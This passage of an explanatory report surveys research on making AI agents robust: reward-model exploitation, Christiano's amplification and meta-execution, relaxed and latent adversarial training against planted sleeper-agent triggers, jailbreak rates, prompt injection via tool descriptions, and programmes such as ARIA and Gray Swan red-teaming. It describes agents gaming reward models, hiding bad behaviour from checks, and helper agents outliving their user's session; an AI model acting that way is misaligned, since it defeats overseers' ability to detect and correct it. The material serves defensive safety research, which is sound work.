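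A critic of FAR.AI's argument replied online that a reward model doesn't have to resist every trick. If people keep checking the agent's latest behaviour and correcting the reward model, its flaws create more work for them but don't make the agent less safe, and larger models have so far needed less of that work. A defender answered that the work could grow exponentially if people had to correct most tricks one by one. Training might also reward a bad behaviour before anyone noticed it, and later corrections might teach the agent to hide the behaviour better.

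One remedy is to return the agent to an earlier version after each correction and retrain it with the improved reward model. The agent then keeps nothing it learned from the mistaken reward, and the reward model only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick.

### Will anyone solve robustness in time?

In March 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they would never solve it. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could always trick a system into giving up an extra 10% in a trade.

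Adversarial robustness might be solved late, as happened in cryptography. For decades, codebreakers defeated most ciphers. The US encryption standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, had survived intense study when FAR.AI was writing. A late solution would still leave developers using vulnerable helper systems to train the first transformative ones. If no solution ever came, rival AI systems might deter one another as nuclear powers do, though it is much harder to identify who launched a cyberattack than a missile.

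These forecasts rest partly on the belief that a well-resourced attacker could defeat every existing system, which Nasr and colleagues' attacks on 12 defences support. They also rest on the assumption that progress will remain slow without a new insight, for which the evidence is more mixed. SecPO greatly reduced the success of several adaptive attacks, but some still worked. None of these experiments measured whether an attack could cause a catastrophe, which is the subject of FAR.AI's definition.

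FAR.AI's researchers are more hopeful about designs that tolerate fallible helpers. They would keep the main system from querying its auditors and use several checks that work in different ways, so that the system would have to fool all of them to escape notice.

### Random failures and reliable tricks

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed two ways of combining fallible agents into a better one. Reliability amplification deals with failures that happen at random. If each agent behaves badly 1% of the time, a job that needs ten of them to behave well will fail almost 10% of the time. To prevent this, three copies could discuss each decision, propose an action each and vote on the proposals. If two good copies can always outvote a bad one, the group fails only when at least two copies are bad:

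3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 0.03%. The copies must be roughly equal in ability, because a much cleverer bad copy could still influence the vote. The good copies must also be able to agree on an answer.

Voting doesn't help if the same email fools all three copies. Security amplification therefore aims to turn an agent that behaves badly on some inputs into one whose bad inputs are harder to find. If each round made an attacker's search ten times longer, ten rounds would make it ten billion times longer. Between rounds, developers would train a fast model to imitate the slow group, so that the computation needed didn't also multiply. That training can introduce new weaknesses, which the method doesn't remove.

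### How meta-execution splits up an email

Christiano's proposed method, meta-execution, divides a question among many copies of an agent, called workers here. Each worker receives a short message in which labels stand for any longer material. The worker can look at what is behind a label, ask another worker a question, or reply. Suppose the question is whether an email asks for payment to a new account:

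1. The first worker sees the question and the label EMAIL, but not the email itself.
2. The label leads to a chain of separate words. Other workers go along the chain looking for full stops, and return a label for each sentence.
3. The first worker asks whether SENTENCE-3 tells the reader to pay someone.
4. The worker who receives that question asks others about the separate words. One of them sees only "transfer" and replies that it can mean sending money.
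5. From the replies, the workers build a description: the reader should send AMOUNT to ACCOUNT.
6. Two more workers compare ACCOUNT with the saved account number, one digit at a time, and find a difference.
7. The first worker answers yes.

No worker has read even one complete sentence. CaMeL's planner also refers to emails by name, but its quarantined reader still reads them whole.

Christiano imagines an agent that goes wrong whenever it encounters the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, an attacker can't simply send the phrase, because each worker sees only one word of it. The attacker would have to get a worker to put the phrase together. Workers could make this harder by varying their wording at random, even if nobody knows that the phrase is dangerous.

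Splitting up the email still wouldn't expose a lie, such as a false account number.

### How simple do the fragments have to be?

Christiano sketched an argument that the fragments would be safer than the whole. Imagine a process that generates questions at random, and let μ(Q) be the chance that it produces question Q. The complexity of Q is then −log₂ μ(Q), so rarer questions are more complex. Half the time, the process picks a larger question and then one of the *N* smaller questions that workers would ask while answering it. If a small question could come from any of *M* equally likely larger ones, then

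μ(small question) ≥ M × μ(one larger question) / 2N

When each larger question leads to 16 smaller ones, a small question is simpler than its source if it could have come from more than 32 larger ones, which means it must leave out more than log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information about its source. "Are these two digits the same?" meets this condition because it could be part of far more than 32 tasks.

If workers can keep splitting questions until each one is simpler than the simplest attack on a person, an attack on the group must be more complex than an attack on one person. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful person, but he did not feel safe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He also expected to need a better definition of complexity.

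Splitting work into small fragments makes the group less competent. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, gave the example of translation. A translator reads the whole sentence and relies on a feel for both languages that they can't fully explain. If no worker is allowed to read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After several rounds, the group might know no French and only be able to suggest using a dictionary.

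Christiano would accept such losses if the group could still learn to use dictionaries and human experts well. It is an open question whether a large enough group of limited workers could reach any desired level of capability. The bill-paying assistant might also lose some of its ability to spot fraud, because an email's overall tone can give away a forgery.

### Well-behaved workers in a badly behaved group

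In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that this general approach to AI safety was doomed, and announced the winners in *Prize for probable problems*. Half the money went to Wei Dai for a post and discussion about how hard it is to teach corrigibility in small pieces. A corrigible agent is honest, follows its user's instructions and helps people correct its mistakes.

An attacker might not need to fool any of the workers, as a commenter called eric_langlois pointed out in a comment that won $3,000. A group that can answer general questions can probably carry out any computation, so the right input might make it run the attacker's program. Hackers do something similar when they make a program run its own harmless instructions in an order they choose. William Saunders added that workers who see only fragments may find it harder to detect such an input. Smaller fragments could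 therefore protect each worker but make the group more vulnerable to this attack.

The instructions for splitting tasks can also contain mistakes. Christiano gave an example in which every step looks innocent. One worker asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. Another asks which action would best serve those values. The group is now pursuing its own idea of the user's interests, which may be wrong, even though no worker decided to stop taking the user's instructions.

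Christiano later added a note to the original proposal saying that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own but that the basic approach was still plausible. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* argues more broadly that answers to one objection seem to make other difficulties worse, and that no concrete version of the whole scheme appears to work.

Christiano spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution and came away more optimistic, but his experiments didn't test whether it made attacks harder. Someone who later searched the forum LessWrong for the two terms found one passing reference in three years. Meta-execution is an interesting idea, but it has serious known problems and hasn't been tested against real attackers.

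### Does a safe AI have to withstand every hostile input?

Wei Dai hoped that AI could be made safe without being robust to adversarial inputs, because such robustness seemed too hard to achieve. Christiano replied that an AI would only have to withstand adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power.

Dai doubted that this made the problem easier, and knew of only two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove it secure, but "no smarter than the best AI" is hard to define precisely enough for a proof. The other is to find the weaknesses before the adversary does, but even a slightly smarter adversary could find some that the defenders had missed. Testers also need someone to judge which results count as catastrophic, and that person may not recognise all of them.

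Christiano agreed that adversarial training was the only serious candidate at the time, and hoped that amplification could strengthen it. The disagreement is about whether developers can remove a weakness without first finding it. If they can, as meta-execution was supposed to allow with the dangerous phrase, they don't have to be smarter than the attacker. Otherwise, Dai's objection seems right.

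The problem would remain even without hostile users. Christiano pointed out that a system that searches hard for whatever earns a person's approval is likely to find the cases where that person's judgement fails. The search then has the same effect as an adversary, as in FAR.AI's example of an agent that exploits its reward model.

### Describing an input that nobody can produce

Ordinary adversarial training needs inputs that make the agent misbehave, and testers can't always produce them. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger discusses Christiano's example of an agent that behaves well until it reads the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The agent could check the factors with one multiplication, but a tester couldn't supply them. The bill-paying assistant might misbehave only when an email carries the electricity company's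 valid digital signature, which a tester can't forge but a thief with the company's stolen key could produce.

Even without such a trigger, a clean test record gives limited assurance. Suppose an agent has behaved acceptably on *n* inputs, and its developers began with no idea of its failure rate. (They considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely.) The chance of at least one failure in the next *m* inputs is then

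m / (m + n + 1)

After a million successful tests, the chance of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 inputs and 50% over the next million. These estimates assume that the new inputs resemble the tests, but an attacker will look for inputs that don't.

Christiano's solution, relaxed adversarial training, lets the testing model describe a bad input instead of producing it. The description, called a pseudo-input, might be "an email that contains the factors of RSA-2048". A stronger overseer then estimates two probabilities, and in Hubinger's version the agent's penalty is their product:

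penalty = P(an input fits the description) × P(the agent behaves unacceptably, if one does)

If the first probability is one in 1,000 and the second is 90%, the penalty is 0.0009. Training can reduce this penalty without anyone factoring the number.

Christiano required that the agent can fairly easily behave acceptably on every permitted description, and that the tester can easily find a description that exposes bad behaviour if there is any. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone", because no agent could behave well on those.

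The overseer can't run the agent on an input that doesn't exist, so it has to predict the agent's behaviour from its internal workings. Hubinger therefore considers better tools for understanding models the core of the problem. In his version the overseer is an amplified copy of the agent, and training might teach the agent to fool it too. One commenter worried that penalising the agent would only make its bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger replied that the check has to work only until the agent becomes deceptive, and that before then developers face the more ordinary problem of a model overfitting to the check. The checks therefore have to start before the agent becomes deceptive.

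### Disturbing the model's internal state

Nobody has to put a pseudo-input into words to make the search easier. In latent adversarial training, developers disturb the numbers inside the model instead of changing its input. Let *f* be the part of the model that turns an input into an internal state, and *g* the part that turns this state into an answer. Training then aims for

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ], with δ no larger than a set limit

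Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss and *y* is the correct answer, as in ordinary adversarial training, and δ is the disturbance. A hidden trigger must change the model's internal state to work, so the search may find a similar state without finding the trigger. The search also covers states that no real input could produce.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, planted eight hidden triggers in an image classifier and then retrained it on clean images. They scored each method on a combination of ordinary accuracy and robustness. Latent adversarial training produced a 68% greater improvement than standard adversarial training, both on 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and on triggers that were small patches in the picture. Its improvement was only 1.5% greater on triggers that were natural features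 of the picture. In a text classification test, the differences were about 1%. With some settings, both methods made a language model more susceptible to its trigger.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, searched for disturbances to a model's internal states that led to a specific bad behaviour. In one test, they used a jailbreak in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. The jailbreak succeeded 48.8% of the time against Llama-3-8B, 13.5% after ordinary training to refuse harmful requests, and 6.8% when that training also included the disturbances. The researchers still found jailbreaks by hand.

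Sheshadri and colleagues also used the method to weaken hidden triggers without knowing what the triggers were, and suggest that it solves the problem of "sleeper agents". Hubinger and others had trained a model to behave harmfully when a prompt implied that the year was 2024, and found that ordinary adversarial training could strengthen this behaviour. But Sheshadri and colleagues had at least a vague idea of the bad behaviour they wanted to remove, which a developer may not have.

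*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports stronger results with a related method. A single training update removed a simple trigger from Gemma 2 9B. Removing a harder trigger, which made the model write insecure code, took about 2,000 examples. The method stopped only about half of jailbreak attacks when the attacker could set the numbers that represent a prompt's words to any values.

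None of these experiments tested Hubinger's overseer or an agent with tools. The experimenters had planted the triggers themselves, so they could try them afterwards to check that they no longer worked. A developer who suspected an unknown trigger in the bill-paying assistant could not run this test.

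## Who is trying to build such agents, and what have they delivered?

Most defences that researchers have tested come from small teams, each with its own method. Some governments, foundations and companies run larger programmes. Programmes for developing mathematical guarantees have so far produced more tools and open questions than finished protection. Others try to lower failure rates by attacking agents, or bring experts together to agree on basic precautions.

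### Verified software around an unverified agent

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a government body that funds ambitious, risky research. Its £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*, aims to provide mathematical guarantees that AI-written code and control systems work correctly and fail safely. David Dalrymple, who also led the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI, launched the programme with three parts. One group of researchers would build tools for writing mathematical models and checking proofs, another would train AI to use the tools, and a third would test the results on real problems such as balancing an energy grid.

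ARIA dropped the training part in November 2025, just before applications were due to close. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that commercial models would probably soon have many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help.

ARIA later cancelled the next round of real-world applications too. It had hoped to demonstrate a way of offering AI to users that carried far less risk than a general chat service. ARIA had assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, but it now considers this assumption false. Existing projects will run to their planned end. In one, a team did useful groundwork by interviewing more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, building mathematical models of the processes and identifying the most promising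 uses. The team has not yet produced a working system with a guarantee.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which Nora Ammann now directs, published a revised plan in May 2026. The *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* notes that agents write software much faster than anyone can check it, and proposes using AI for the modelling and proving as well. The programme is building an open-source toolkit for this and will demonstrate it mainly in cybersecurity. A call for proposals, open until 1 July 2026, offered funding to build and verify security-critical components and to test systems as an attacker would.

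Dalrymple's preferred first demonstration was a firewall for connections between two points on the internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for such connections, which were harder for attackers to reach. An AI would write the firewall and a proof that it meets its specification, and a small trusted program would check the proof. The proof has to cover every message the firewall might receive, whereas an AI can learn to pass ordinary tests without solving the problem.

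About a decade ago, HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, set a precedent for ARIA's work by showing that formally verified software could be meaningfully secure. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. ARIA hopes to produce such software faster and at lower cost.

All of this would verify only software around the agent, such as the payment gateway, and not the agent itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the same distinction. It says that formal methods can establish properties of AI-written code, the software around a model and containment measures, but that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced models.

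### Guarantees for agents that learn

*Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, sets out problems the institute wants researchers to solve. It separates problems that researchers have already studied from those where the institute knows of no earlier work. Several in the second group concern traps, hostile inputs and the worst case.

One goal is a learning algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time even if the environment contains traps and the agent's hypotheses don't include the true environment. Kosoy's delegative agent can avoid traps, but its theorem assumes a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true environment. The institute suggests password-guessing games as the standard test.

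Suppose, for example, that a bank's website permanently locks an account after three wrong guesses at a four-digit code. An agent with no hint has a 3-in-10,000 chance of getting in, while the best policy enters the right code. No algorithm can therefore have low regret for every possible code. A useful theorem has to assume the agent gets some help, such as an advisor, or compare the agent with a policy that doesn't know the code either.

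Other questions are closer to current language models:

- Can researchers treat an injected instruction as a disturbance in the model's representation of its prompt, and calculate how many malicious examples would force a given error rate?
- After someone discovers a successful attack, how much extra data or adjustment would provably rule it out without retraining the model from scratch?
- How does the power of an adversary limit the harm that a mistake can do, from a typing error in a hospital note to a hundredfold overdose?

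The last of these matters because many guarantees allow for rare failures. Some methods of overseeing AI come with a proof that the system is honest in all but a fraction ε of cases, and UK AISI asks how to restrict what the system can do in the rest. Even if a proof established that the bill-paying assistant handles 99.9% of payments correctly, it would still get about one in 1,000 wrong, and that one could empty the account. If the gateway refused every payment above $200, the expected loss over 1,000 payments would be at most about $200.

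The same agenda calls robustness guarantees "our only line of defence" once a model operates in open environments. That seems too strong, because a payment limit still works after the model has been fooled.

UK AISI also wants to know whether infra-Bayesian learners, or similar ones, would settle into stable behaviour when they face new opponents every round, and how much they could lose in the worst case. An assistant that deals with many companies' agents would be in roughly this position. Another problem is how to weigh hypotheses so that simple ones are favoured but an agent can still plan in a reasonable time. Without a solution, the guarantees would apply to idealised learners that nobody can run.

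### Paying people to break agents

Gray Swan runs recurring competitions with the more modest aim of finding attacks that work, so that developers can fix some of the weaknesses and buyers can compare models. The UK AI Security Institute worked with Gray Swan on the study of the 2025 competition, and developers have their models tested in later rounds.

Reflection AI used several of Gray Swan's services before releasing its model Beam: the automated attacker Shade, a test in Gray Swan's arena for indirect prompt injection, a public challenge that paid people for successful attacks, and a test of whether the model cheats to obtain a reward. Another company, Irregular, assessed Beam's hacking abilities.

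Testing before release is especially important for a model like Beam, whose parameters anyone can download, because a later fix protects only those who install it.

### What two groups of experts recommend

In 2025 the foundation Schmidt Sciences, the research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks held a workshop to turn scattered warnings about agents into a list of tasks. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) reported the results that June. It divides the work into protecting agents from attackers, protecting what users entrust to agents, and protecting everyone else from malicious agents.

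Nichols and colleagues describe an "abstraction mismatch" between traditional access controls and the changing behaviour of an agent. For example, a conventional rule might allow the bill-paying assistant to send email, when the user only means to let it answer the electricity company about this bill. They call for more flexible ways of granting authority, and for separating data from instructions.

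To make agents resistant to attack, they recommend a common reference design, so that engineers can look for weak points in the same places and describe them in the same terms. An agent that fails should fall back to a known safe state, and its owner should be able to restore or discard it. They also want a "bill of materials" listing an agent's components, and logs that nobody can alter, because an agent's own account of its actions may be wrong.

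The report labels each task by type. It treats a bill of materials as engineering work, and learning to attack agents well enough to evaluate them as still partly an open problem. Tracking versions is harder than it sounds because an agent combines many parts that change separately, and it may behave differently even when none of them has changed.

The Singapore Consensus followed a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including least privilege and adversarial resilience, which it defines as the ability to withstand, detect and recover from attacks. It divides the work as follows:

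| Who | To limit what the agent can do | To prepare for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | No separate task | Attack the model before release |
| Agent developers | Grant permissions for the current task, check tool requests before they run and limit how often they occur | Attack the whole agent, including its tools and its dealings with other agents, and repeat this as its abilities change |
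| Companies that deploy the agent | Require fresh approval for anything outside the task, and avoid giving the agent broad access to the host machine | Simulate compromised tools and suppliers |
| Cloud platforms | Provide isolated environments with restricted files and networks | Offer automated scans for vulnerabilities |

Least privilege is among the principles that governments and companies agree on most. China's industry ministry has told organisations not to run agents with administrator privileges, and Singapore's regulators want companies to limit each agent's tools. OpenAI turns off network access by default for its programming agent Codex. According to the Singapore Consensus, however, least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation. These recommendations also come with little evidence of how much each one reduces successful attacks.

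The contributors are more cautious about making models robust. They call adversarial training a standard but flawed defence, and suggest doing more of it and changing how it works, for instance with latent adversarial training. They acknowledge that developers have made attacks take much more effort.

### Researchers who do not test each other's defences

Participants in the 2025 workshop repeatedly complained that they had no standard environment for comparing defences. In a July 2026 review, Rashidi found that this was still largely true of research on sandboxes and permissions for programming agents. Of the 39 papers reviewed, 31 date from 2025 or 2026, so the field has grown quickly. But the five papers on isolation and the six on access control each used their own attacks, and none compared its design with one from the other group. A company choosing between a stronger sandbox and narrower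 permissions can't learn from these papers which would stop more attacks, or whether it needs both.

Researchers also make little use of attacks that others have already collected. The study that bypassed most of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands produced a set of tests, but none of the papers proposing new isolation or access controls used it. Rashidi points out that running those tests would need no new infrastructure.

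Two groups may be solving the same problem without realising it, as neither cites the other. One studies agents that check something and then act after it has changed. For instance, a user might approve a payment form on a web page that changes before the agent clicks. The other group studies tools that agents connect to through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. An agent may accept a tool's description once and trust it from then on, although the description can contain hostile instructions. Checking again immediately before acting could help in both cases.

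Rashidi describes a survey that found academic papers barely study the controls companies rely on most, such as asking users for approval or having them set rules in advance.

Rashidi did the review alone and did not search exhaustively, and a missing citation doesn't prove that researchers were unaware of related work. The review also left out defences that only filter or interpret text, and researchers do often test those on a shared benchmark, AgentDojo.

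### Work that still needs doing

Rashidi considers mistakes in the rules themselves one of the most important neglected subjects. ARIA's proofs would not prevent such mistakes. None of the 39 papers measured how often people write permissions that are too broad or contradict one another. People may write overly broad permissions because narrower ones take longer to write.

None of the papers on access control addressed agents that take harmless-looking actions nobody requested. Rashidi suggests replaying recorded examples of such actions against existing permission systems to see how many the systems would block.

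Groups of agents are attracting more organised attention. The Singapore Consensus cites a June 2026 joint publication by Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA and Google's charitable arm on expanding safety research for a world of many agents. The Consensus still lists the governance of such groups as a pressing problem. It also lists agents that keep improving themselves, because a test result may no longer apply once the agent has changed.

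Their companion report does not cover agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goals, or how to retire an agent safely. A user who stops using the bill-paying assistant would have to cancel its credentials, end its background tasks, shut down any helper agents it had started, and delete or export its stored notes. If they only deleted the app, a helper agent could keep reading their mail with a password that still worked.
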